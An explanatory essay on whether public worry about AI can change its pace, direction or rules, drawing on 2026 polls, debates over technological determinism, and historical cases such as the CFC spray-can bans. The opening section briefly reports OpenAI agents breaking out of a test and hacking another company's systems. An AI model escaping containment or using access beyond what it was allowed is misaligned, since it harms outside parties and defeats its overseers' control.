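# Does worrying about AI progress help or hinder shaping its outcomes?

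## What does it mean for worry to shape AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, develop nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. People worry that these systems will take jobs, that criminals will misuse them, that the data centres running them will push up electricity bills, and that later versions will escape human control. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave people fresh reason for the last fear in the summer of 2026, when it disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a test and hacked into another company's systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

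People disagree about whether worrying about AI does any good. Some think public concern and campaigning can change how fast AI develops, what form it takes and what rules govern it. Others think nobody can do much about its course and would rather put the effort into preparing. Still others think alarm makes matters worse.

### From a feeling to a decision

Worry is a feeling, and by itself it changes nothing outside the person who has it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), expects driverless trucks to threaten his job and says he has no control over what happens. Public concern about a technology is worry widespread enough to show in polls, votes or consumer behaviour. Advocacy is organised effort to turn concern into decisions by governments, companies or researchers. For example,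 the American campaign group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in early December 2026 for a halt to all frontier AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Concern and advocacy can exist without each other. A few advocates can persuade a minister or a scientific committee on an issue the public has never heard of, and the public can stay uneasy for years without asking for anything in particular. A lot therefore depends on salience, which is how much an issue influences people when they vote or act. Ordinary opinion polls mostly measure what people think about an issue, while exit polls, like those of November 2026, come somewhat closer to measuring its salience.

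Worry might shape AI by changing any of four things. Pace is how soon a capability arrives. Direction is which designs and uses developers pursue, such as whether they build in the "kill switch" that some members of Congress want. Rules of use determine who may deploy a system, for what purpose and with what checks. Readiness is how well society can cope when the capability arrives, which depends, for instance, on whether hospitals have secured their networks and whether workers who lose their jobs have something to fall back on.

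Steering a technology means changing its pace, direction or rules. Preparation means making society better able to withstand or use the technology, whatever its pace. The most demanding kind of steering is restraint, which means delaying, limiting or giving up a technology that somebody could have developed. A moratorium, an agreed or imposed halt that is usually temporary, is one form of restraint. Distinguishing these terms prevents many misunderstandings. For example, a law that requires companies to report accidents may be a real success for its campaigners without changing the pace of development.

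### The positions

The case for worrying starts from the fact that people who make technologies need things from other people. A frontier AI company needs investors, electricity, building permits, chips, customers, staff and the tolerance of the law. Each need gives somebody a chance to refuse or set a condition. There may be more such chances than with most technologies, because so few companies work at the frontier and their data centres are enormous and hard to hide. If the public stays quiet, the companies set the terms by default, according to their own interests. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at a research institute that favours compulsory audits of AI developers, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and several states had begun passing laws. Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable expects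 resistance to regulation to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken. Both views require only that worry shift the odds enough to justify the effort, even if it doesn't work every time.

The opposite case has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger one, technological determinism, holds that technical possibility and competition determine what gets built, so human choice changes little. Few people argue this without qualification, though a New Mexican of retirement age in the Los Angeles Times story came close when she said that once the ball is rolling it progresses fast on its own. The weaker and more common version accepts that people could choose differently but doubts that they will, because the gains from AI are large and go immediately to whoever builds it, while the harms come later and fall on everyone. A company that holds back loses ground to its rivals, and a country that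 holds back loses ground to other countries, which is President Trump's stated reason for opposing a slowdown while China is competing. On this view, a campaign for restraint works only if it succeeds nearly everywhere. Preparation can work locally, since one city can secure its water system without anyone else's agreement, and that work is useful whether the dangerous capability comes in two years or in ten.

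These two camps disagree partly about how much pressure can change the pace and direction of AI, and partly about whether campaigning and preparation compete for resources. There is little reason to choose between the two unless they need the same money, the same few experts or the same hours of a legislature's time.

The claim that worry does harm is in tension with determinism, because anyone who thinks alarm has wrecked an industry, provoked an arms race or produced foolish laws accepts that alarm affects outcomes. Frightened governments may race to get a technology before their rivals do. Advocates who predict disaster by a certain date may lose credibility when the date passes. If one party adopts an issue, the other may reject it for that reason, and a panicked legislature may write rules that miss the danger. The opposite of each effect is also possible, so we can only learn how often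 each occurs by looking at actual cases.

### Routes, and ways to fail

Campaigners talk most about shaping AI through law. Worried voters press legislators, who pass a new law, or a regulator applies an existing one more broadly. This process is slow. The Associated Press described several AI bills in Congress in late 2026, some of them bipartisan, with no agreement on what a final bill should include or whether federal rules should override state rules.

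Companies can decide faster, since a chief executive doesn't need a majority vote. They may act to keep customers and employees, or to prevent a law they would like less. In September 2026 the heads of six American technology companies signed an accord with Trump that includes outside audits of their safety practices. As CNA noted in *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. So it may be the beginning of real oversight or just an easy way to answer public concern.

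Researchers also choose what to study, what to publish and whom to work for. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, another frontier developer, publicly resigned because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. If enough skilled people did the same, a company would slow down. But if only the most cautious resign, the remaining staff are less cautious on average, which may defeat the purpose of resigning.

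Worry can also shape AI through money and infrastructure. Investors price in rules before anyone has written them, and local opposition can delay construction. After the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections of November 2026, NDTV reported one-day falls of 5.5% in the Nasdaq share index and 9.3% in the shares of the chip maker Nvidia, which it linked to fears of tighter scrutiny of data centres. A fall in share prices does not necessarily mean slower technical progress, though. Praveen Agrawal, a banking executive, told the broadcaster that capacity already under construction should be enough for frontier AI through 2028 and that the risk was to later projects. The investor Ritesh Malik expected a Democratic Congress to change the terms of the AI race but not stop it. Both men were forecasting and neither offered a comparison, but their distinction between the pace of AI development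 and the terms on which it happens is the right one to watch.

Worry can fail on any of these routes by having no effect, which is probably the most common result and the one that leaves the fewest traces. It can hit the wrong target, as when neighbours drive a data centre out of one county and the company builds it in the next. Or it can backfire and produce the opposite of what worried people wanted.

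### The warning that came to nothing

To judge whether worry or a campaign made a difference, we would need to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. Warnings are also hard to judge because if people heed one and avert the danger, the predicted harm never happens and the person who gave the warning looks foolish.

The American sociologist Robert Merton discussed the problem in a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of social action. He observed that a public prediction becomes a new fact in the situation it describes, and people may respond to it in ways that make it false. His example of such a self-defeating prophecy was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow poorer. Socialist agitation based on that forecast helped workers organise and bargain collectively, which slowed the process Marx had predicted. In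 a later essay, Merton described the better-known self-fulfilling prophecy, in which depositors who hear that a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Worry backfires in the same way when it starts an arms race, because a government convinced that its rival is racing begins to race.

When people take precautions against a danger and nothing happens, they may learn little about whether the danger was real. Suppose an observer thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or nonexistent, and that a real one would have an 80% chance of striking if ignored but only a 5% chance if people took precautions. If people take the precautions, the chance that nothing happens is 95% if the danger is real and 100% if it isn't, so seeing nothing happen lowers the observer's belief in the danger only from 50% to about 49%. If everyone had ignored the warning and nothing had happened,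 that belief would have fallen to about 17%. More effective precautions make a quiet outcome even less informative. People still disagree about how real the danger was in the case of the year 2000 computer problem, when programmers repaired date code before the deadline and little then broke.

However, this argument doesn't support alarmists either. A disaster may not happen because people heeded a warning or because the warning was baseless, so its absence alone doesn't show whether the campaigner or the sceptic was right. The evidence must come from something other than the final outcome, and three tests help to find it.

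Worry has shaped AI if something changed, worry caused the change, and the change was what the worried people wanted. A cancelled project, an altered design or an enforced rule counts for much more than a speech or a declaration of intent. Worry may not be the cause, since technologies also stall because they cost too much or work badly, and governments adopt rules that industry wanted anyway. The evidence that worry was the cause is stronger if the decision came after the concern, if the people who made it gave the concern as their reason when they had no motive to flatter campaigners, and if similar places with less concern decided otherwise. The result also has to be compared with what the worried people wanted, because a campaign can transform an industry and leave the original danger unchanged or make it larger.

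### How worried people are

The same caution applies to concern itself, because a poll result depends heavily on the question. In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a survey organisation, asked American adults about the speed of AI's development. Of those surveyed, 64% said "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". Around three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast".

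That large majority was not new. In February, before the summer's incidents, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing "too quickly", while 19% were content with the pace and 16% were unsure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In July 2023, YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters for a think tank that favours caution, and 72% preferred to slow AI down while 8% wanted to speed it up (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). The three figures do not form a trend because the wording and samples differ, but they make it hard to attribute the political stir of autumn 2026 to a sudden change of mind about speed. If public opinion was behind it, the more likely cause is that the issue had become more important to people.

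Other measures of public opinion have shifted. The economist Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls that drew their respondents at random. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were "more concerned than excited" about AI in daily life and 9% were "more excited than concerned". That ratio of more than five to one was up from about two to one in 2021. Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults in May 2026, and nearly four in ten said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Attitudes had been improving for two years before that, as Semafor noted in *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

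Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have polled people about AI most often. In their online poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one; the other half were unsure or gave no answer. The negative share had been 36% in August, but a rise that small could be chance in a sample of that size. In the September poll, 55% called slowing AI development a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In early October, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. In the November poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

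The share of people who fear for human survival depends on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Roser fairly reads this as a majority believing that the risk exists, but the question sets a low bar. When Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October to rate the risk of extinction, 33% called it high, as ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In the same poll, 57% said that AI is bad for society, yet half said that it is good for them personally.

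Worry about work has a similar gap. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that only 27% of workers feared technology would make their own jobs obsolete, though that was up seven points from a year before. People who expect the harm to fall on others can be sincerely concerned and still do little about it.

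People who worry about AI also want different things. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% chose the safe development of AI over staying ahead of the rest of the world. But when CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about speed and competition separately that same month, most said that America must develop AI faster than China, and also that development should slow down. Very few wanted it to stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Irreplaceable calls for a halt at the frontier, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. A one-year delay would be roughly what most of the public asked for, but it would be a defeat for Sanders.

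## Can anyone change the course of a technology?

A one-year delay, a halt at the frontier and a permanent ban on superintelligence all require that somebody can change the course of AI. Technological determinists doubt that anybody can. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of their case. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they close the essay with a job advertisement for software engineers. They gain if readers find the argument convincing, but that isn't evidence of whether it is sound.

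### The determinist case

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before people could generate it. Barnett and colleagues call these dependencies a "tech tree." They argue that people discover the tree rather than design it, and offer two kinds of evidence.

Simultaneous invention is one reason to think that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist, whoever makes it. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium, and neither knew of the other. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on 14 February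 1876. Barnett and colleagues make the same argument about AI. They estimate that the computing power needed to train OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

Barnett and colleagues also note that separate civilisations arrived at similar inventions, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will eventually find. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, dyed cotton clothing, currency, a concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies.

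Those who give up a useful technology then lose ground to competitors who adopt it. The essay accepts that governments have constrained nuclear power, but argues that this was possible only because a country without reactors can burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Human cloning is not yet a clear exception, because it would take decades or longer to give a country any advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

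They argue that AI promises large gains quickly and in almost every kind of work, so a country that refused it would soon fall behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to eventually outcompete AI that assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use, even though they cannot forgo it entirely. This is hard to reconcile with their opening claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, whatever it chooses. In the polls, worried people mostly ask for delay and regulation.

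### What the coincidences prove

There are many more documented examples of simultaneous invention. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, as the writer Brian Potter recounts in an essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025). But we can't tell from these lists how often simultaneous invention happens, because they leave out everything that only one person thought of.

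The economist Clancy gathered data on this question in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but the chance of this happening on any given project was only about 2.5%. Structural biology is unusually easy to study because researchers deposit nearly every protein model they make in a shared database, and about 2.9% of proteins there had more than one independent discoverer. For patents, Clancy compared the 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first that the American patent office decided from 1998 to 2014 with 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of about 0.02%. If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else will publish it stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is still 54–67%.

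Those figures are for an average idea, which AI is not. Researchers crowd around problems that look important. In the protein data, the most popular cluster drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance that an idea stays unpublished for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust but the positions of its branches and twigs are not. Since so many people expect AI to be important, the determinists are probably right that it doesn't depend on any single researcher or company.

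Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that one person's abstention achieves little, but weak evidence about what happens when a whole society abstains. If Bell's lawyer had not filed when he did, Gray might well have got the telephone patent, but a law against telephones would have stopped them both. Inventors who arrive at the same thing at the same time have usually read the same journals and hope to sell to the same kind of customer, so a campaign that changes funding, law or demand affects them all.

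When war or politics separates scientists, their work diverges. Clancy describes research finding that the titles of scientific papers from the two sides of the First World War grew less similar with each year of fighting. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans had barely studied. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck for twenty years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could help with, and then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

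The comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards has similar gaps. Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied to the Mechanize essay in *Technocalvinism*, which points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of draught animals, but Drago answers that people can push a cart or a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. A determinist can say that all these places eventually got wheels, states and concrete, but they often got them from outsiders, and a prediction with no time limit can never be proved wrong.

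These cases show how much timing can matter. After ten thousand years of supposed convergence, Cortés crossed the ocean with steel and guns that the Aztecs did not have, and that gap helped destroy their civilisation. But the cases don't show that anybody steered technology. A society can miss an invention without deciding against it, and there is no known Aztec debate about the dangers of carts.

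### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

The strongest part of the determinist case is competition, and the best test of it is to look for valuable technologies that people held back anyway. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that such cases are common. She listed technologies that had progressed or spread much more slowly because of concerns about safety or ethics, and that she guessed had substantial economic value. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes between organisms) and a great deal of medical research. For example, from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers in several countries have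 also almost entirely avoided genetically modifying humans, without any explicit agreement between those countries.

Grace thinks people overrate economic forces in general. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. This suggests that a huge potential benefit may not be enough to get something built promptly. The delay came from neglect rather than restraint, though, so it offers little evidence about campaigns.

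Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he noted that many needed much further analysis. He described some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. American planners abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, and planned but never built a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Even with nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues chose as their true test, governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they had started or considered.

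That last figure is evidence against the idea that competition forces everyone to follow. It is weaker evidence against the idea that restraint cannot keep a technology out of the world, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and some of the states that gave up their programmes could rely on an ally's arsenal. Which of these points matters for AI depends on the danger. Other countries' choices affect jobs at home only through trade and competition, but a single careless developer anywhere could be enough to create a system that escapes human control.

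Maas's list also provides less evidence about the effect of worry than its length suggests. The causes he gives for delay include bureaucratic infighting, cultural taste, legal confusion and failure to see an opportunity. He attributes restraint to real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. Some of his explanations are also doubtful. He reports that electric cars lost their early share of the American market because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries explain the decline at least as well. The survey therefore supports the claim that technologies are not inevitable more strongly than the claim that campaigns can change their course.

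#### Were they worth having?

Perhaps people only give up technologies that were not worth much. Drago complains that determinists can always claim this afterwards, because they treat any technology that people built as decisive and any that people abandoned as unimportant. To avoid this circular reasoning, someone has to estimate a technology's value without relying on whether people built or abandoned it.

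Grace's research group has tried to estimate the value of three technologies. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to get results faster, would have been worth $1–10 trillion during the Covid-19 pandemic and saved 100,000 to a million lives. For nuclear power in the countries that resisted it, the estimate is $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The ranges are wide, and the group has not investigated a longer list of plausible cases.

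Even if these numbers are right, they measure value to society, not the private gains that drive competition. Barnett and colleagues claim that restraint fails when a technology gives quick and overwhelming advantages *to those who adopt it*. Most of the benefit of cooling the climate through geoengineering would go to people who had not paid for it, and a drug company that ran challenge trials would collect only a small part of what a faster vaccine is worth to the public. Frontier AI offers its developers large private gains, so it should be harder to restrain than geoengineering or challenge trials.

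Selection also hides cases of restraint. As Maas observes, people remember the weapons that got built, while the ones that stayed on paper are mostly forgotten. People later assume that a cancelled project could never have worked, even when those who cancelled it thought it could. His list of 160 cases may therefore miss many others. But it has the same weakness as the old lists of simultaneous inventions, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people went ahead and built. Without that count, the list shows that restraint is possible but not how common it is.

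#### Did it last?

Restraint often did not last. The ban on strep A trials ended after about three decades. Japan took up modern firearms in the nineteenth century, and electric cars came back in the twenty-first. The United States abandoned plans for a nuclear-powered cruise missile and for space-based missile interceptors, both on Maas's list, but Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018 and the American government revived the interceptor idea in 2025. Other restraint has lasted longer. No country has built the giant bomb, and most states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes have not returned to them.

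A ten-year delay is still worth having if somebody uses the time to make the technology safer or society readier for it. Grace warns against reasoning that stalling AI achieves nothing unless it lasts forever, which treats every economic pressure as infinitely strong. But delay can also lead to deaths. The strep A ban is an uncomfortable example for advocates of caution, although it cannot have been the only obstacle to a vaccine, since none had reached the market more than a decade after the ban ended.

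Maas was not optimistic about restraining AI. He found that restraint has been easier when a technology took long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged all of these features to be weak or absent in AI. The polls show that the public has since become much more hostile to AI, but companies still sell each new model, and several compete at the frontier.

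### Predictions that rest on readings of history

People who call a future technology inevitable are inferring it from the past. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), examines how they do so in the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will transform society. AGI means AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks. The paper finds that the disagreement is mostly about how history works and only partly about computers.

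Some forecasters believe that technical progress is exponential. In the early twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams extended the doubling rate of coal extraction to human thought and predicted that progress would become practically vertical by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful argument. He accepts that each technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that a steeper curve always follows, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating towards a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. His critic Theodore Modis fits S-curves to the whole of progress and expects it to level off. Modis has also been wrong, having once expected internet use to settle at about 72%, when in the United States it has passed 90%. Either shape can fit a few decades of data, so forecasters choose between them based on what they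 already believe about history.

Economists offer another reason for doubt. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study that found research productivity, the progress made for a given effort, was halving about every 13 years. If each advance costs more than the last, progress depends on funders continuing to raise their budgets, and they could become unwilling to do so.

An earlier essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*, bases part of its case on measured trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. It says these trends do not waver when people try to shift them. But Moore's law is poor evidence that human choice makes no difference, because thousands of engineers have worked to maintain it. Chip makers treated it as a target and published industry roadmaps to help one another meet it.

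Fisher and Severini think belief in AGI works in a similar way. Companies and governments that consider it inevitable have a strong reason to build it first, so if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is plausible, and fear of losing a race has moved governments before, but they argue this without testing it. Even if their criticism refutes a proof of inevitability, it doesn't show that anyone can steer AI, because progress might stall for technical reasons unrelated to campaigning.

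### Why the timing of control matters

Even if people can steer a technology, they have to choose when to try. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which changes it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s that considered the dust cars raised from untarred roads to be their worst problem. A government acting on that advice would have surfaced the roads and done nothing about exhaust fumes or suburbs that people can reach only by car.

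The dilemma affects experts and the public differently. Most people start to worry about a technology after it has harmed someone, when it is already hard to change. Specialists who warn earlier have a better chance of changing a design but are more likely to focus on the wrong danger. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can correct easily after a mistake and to keep alternatives available. It may be both too early and too late to steer AI, because nobody can say with confidence what the next generation of systems will do and companies have already spent enormous sums on data centres.

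Late control is weak partly because of path dependence, meaning that a process's outcome depends on what happened along the way, including accidents. A simple game called a Pólya urn shows how this works. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The balls might stand for users of two rival designs. Each new user brings in engineers, suppliers and compatible products that make the next user more likely to choose the same design.

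The urn gains one ball with every draw, whatever the colour, so its growth is certain. Its composition is wide open at first. Now suppose that the first three draws are all red, which happens one time in four (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4). The urn holds four red balls and one blue, so the share of red is 4/5. After the next draw this share will be either 5/6, with probability 4/5, or 4/6, with probability 1/5. The average, weighted by those chances, is

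(4/5 × 5/6) + (1/5 × 4/6) = 4/5.

The same calculation works at every later draw, so the expected long-run share of red is 4/5. This is an average over many urns, and about one in sixteen urns whose first three draws are red will still end up mostly blue. But red's advantage is large and lasting, and it comes entirely from three lucky draws.

After three draws, someone who prefers blue could restore even odds by adding three blue balls. If she waits until the urn holds 100 balls, 80 of them red, she will need to add 60. This illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to change as it becomes established. The first half is that after only three draws, nobody may know yet which colour is harmful.

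A passage on such processes, quoted on the blog Snarkmarket, warns against assuming that the winning technology won because it was better. Neural networks, the approach behind today's AI systems, may be an example. Maas suggests that they lost decades because early hardware and funding favoured a rival approach based on explicit symbols and rules. He also grants that the rival's lead was not a permanent lock-in. Neural networks eventually won, which suggests that the simple urn leaves something out.

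In that urn, both colours follow the same rule. If each red ball drawn instead brought back two extra reds, while each blue still brought back one extra blue, red would eventually take over almost the whole urn, whatever happened at the start. Barnett and colleagues in effect believe that full automation is the red ball in this second urn, because a machine that needs no human help will always multiply faster. Drago thinks the rule itself can change. Renewable energy once cost far more than coal, and governments that worried about the climate subsidised it until it could compete. He expects people who want to stay employed to create a similar market for AI that assists them, as long as they still have wages to spend. That hope is reasonable, but solar panels became cheap enough to survive with less support. If AI that assists workers always costs more than AI that replaces them, it will need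 protection indefinitely in every market where the two compete.

### Whether, when and in what form

People who call a technology inevitable often conflate the claims that it will come, that it will come at a particular time, and that it will come in a particular form. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that policy can probably have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that major technological paradigms tend to show up eventually. That seems about right, though "eventually" could mean a long time.

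The determinists' claim that a technology will come is their strongest, at least when many people can see its value and many could build it. Most of the counterexamples are delays, weapons that had substitutes, or inventions that would mainly have benefited people other than the inventor. Powerful AI doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. Still, the tendency is strong but not certain, and human cloning has stayed off the market for a generation.

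The timing of past inventions gives some support to both sides. An analysis reproduced by (Roughly) Daily compared when major inventions appeared with when somebody could straightforwardly have made them. Of 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters came within ten years of becoming possible and all came within fifty. Of the 30 that took more than a century, 29 appeared before 1900. Inventors now seize opportunities much faster than before, which makes long delays harder to achieve. But a quarter of the modern inventions still took more than a decade, without anyone necessarily trying to delay them, and the list excludes anything not yet invented.

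The claim that a technology's form is inevitable has the least support. People who invent the same thing independently often agree on the basic idea but much less often on the details, and early accidents can settle which of several workable designs prevails. Some writers who think much of technology's course is inevitable still see plenty for people to decide. *Human agency at stake* holds that automation is bound to happen but denies that this is what curtails human agency. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, defends another kind of technological determinism but disputes that full automation would be good for people, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour may not treat them well.

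The importance of each of the three claims therefore depends on the campaign. Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence can succeed only if the first claim stays false in every country able to build it. A one-year delay requires only that the timing be somewhat flexible. Members of Congress who want a kill switch in AI systems can accept that the technology is coming, even soon, and still get the design they want.

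## What did public alarm do to aerosols, nuclear power and modified crops?

Most campaigns about AI are too recent to judge by their results, but public alarm about spray cans, nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops is decades old, and researchers have had time to measure some of its effects. Each of these technologies changed course in at least part of the world. People still dispute how much of the change came from alarm, and whether the change made anyone safer. Opponents of nuclear power wanted fewer reactors in order to prevent deaths, so if closing reactors led to more deaths, they failed in their purpose even though they slowed the technology.

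### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used these non-toxic chemicals in refrigerators, foam and aerosol sprays, and the sprays took about half of the world's supply. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

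The chemists Molina and Rowland told reporters that losing a tenth of the ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays, as Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, but asked legislators to wait two or three years for that research.

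Many companies moved away from CFCs in aerosols before the federal ban took effect in 1978. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), this put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American aerosols released 511 million pounds of these gases in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

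That 41% fall had other possible causes besides alarm. Other propellants were cheaper, and some manufacturers had begun switching to them before 1974. Companies could also see a ban coming, since Oregon had already passed one. But most of western Europe had access to the same cheap alternatives and kept using CFCs. European producers sold CFC-free sprays in the United States after its ban, while the industry at home denied that alternatives were available. Price alone doesn't explain the American switch, and stronger public concern is the most plausible reason for the difference.

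The campaign changed the American spray-can industry but did not at first solve the ozone problem. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, as production shifted abroad. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in sprays. Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, treats the national spray-can bans as inadequate on their own.

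Public interest faded once CFC sprays were gone. New reports from the National Academy of Sciences also lowered the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more rules. DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete. The company stopped funding the search when the pressure eased, which is useful evidence that the pressure had been driving it.

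#### How the producers changed sides

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica had been thinning severely every spring. Newspapers called it a hole. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible, but 79 environmental groups in Europe and America soon demanded a complete phase-out within ten years. Officials at DuPont and at the industry's lobbying alliance concluded that the United States would impose strict rules unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs.

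DuPont also had a commercial reason. CFCs had become a commodity with thin profits, but DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's interests, the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation together shaped the international rules. Without public alarm, the threat of regulation would have been much weaker, and DuPont would have had no reason to prefer an international treaty to doing nothing.

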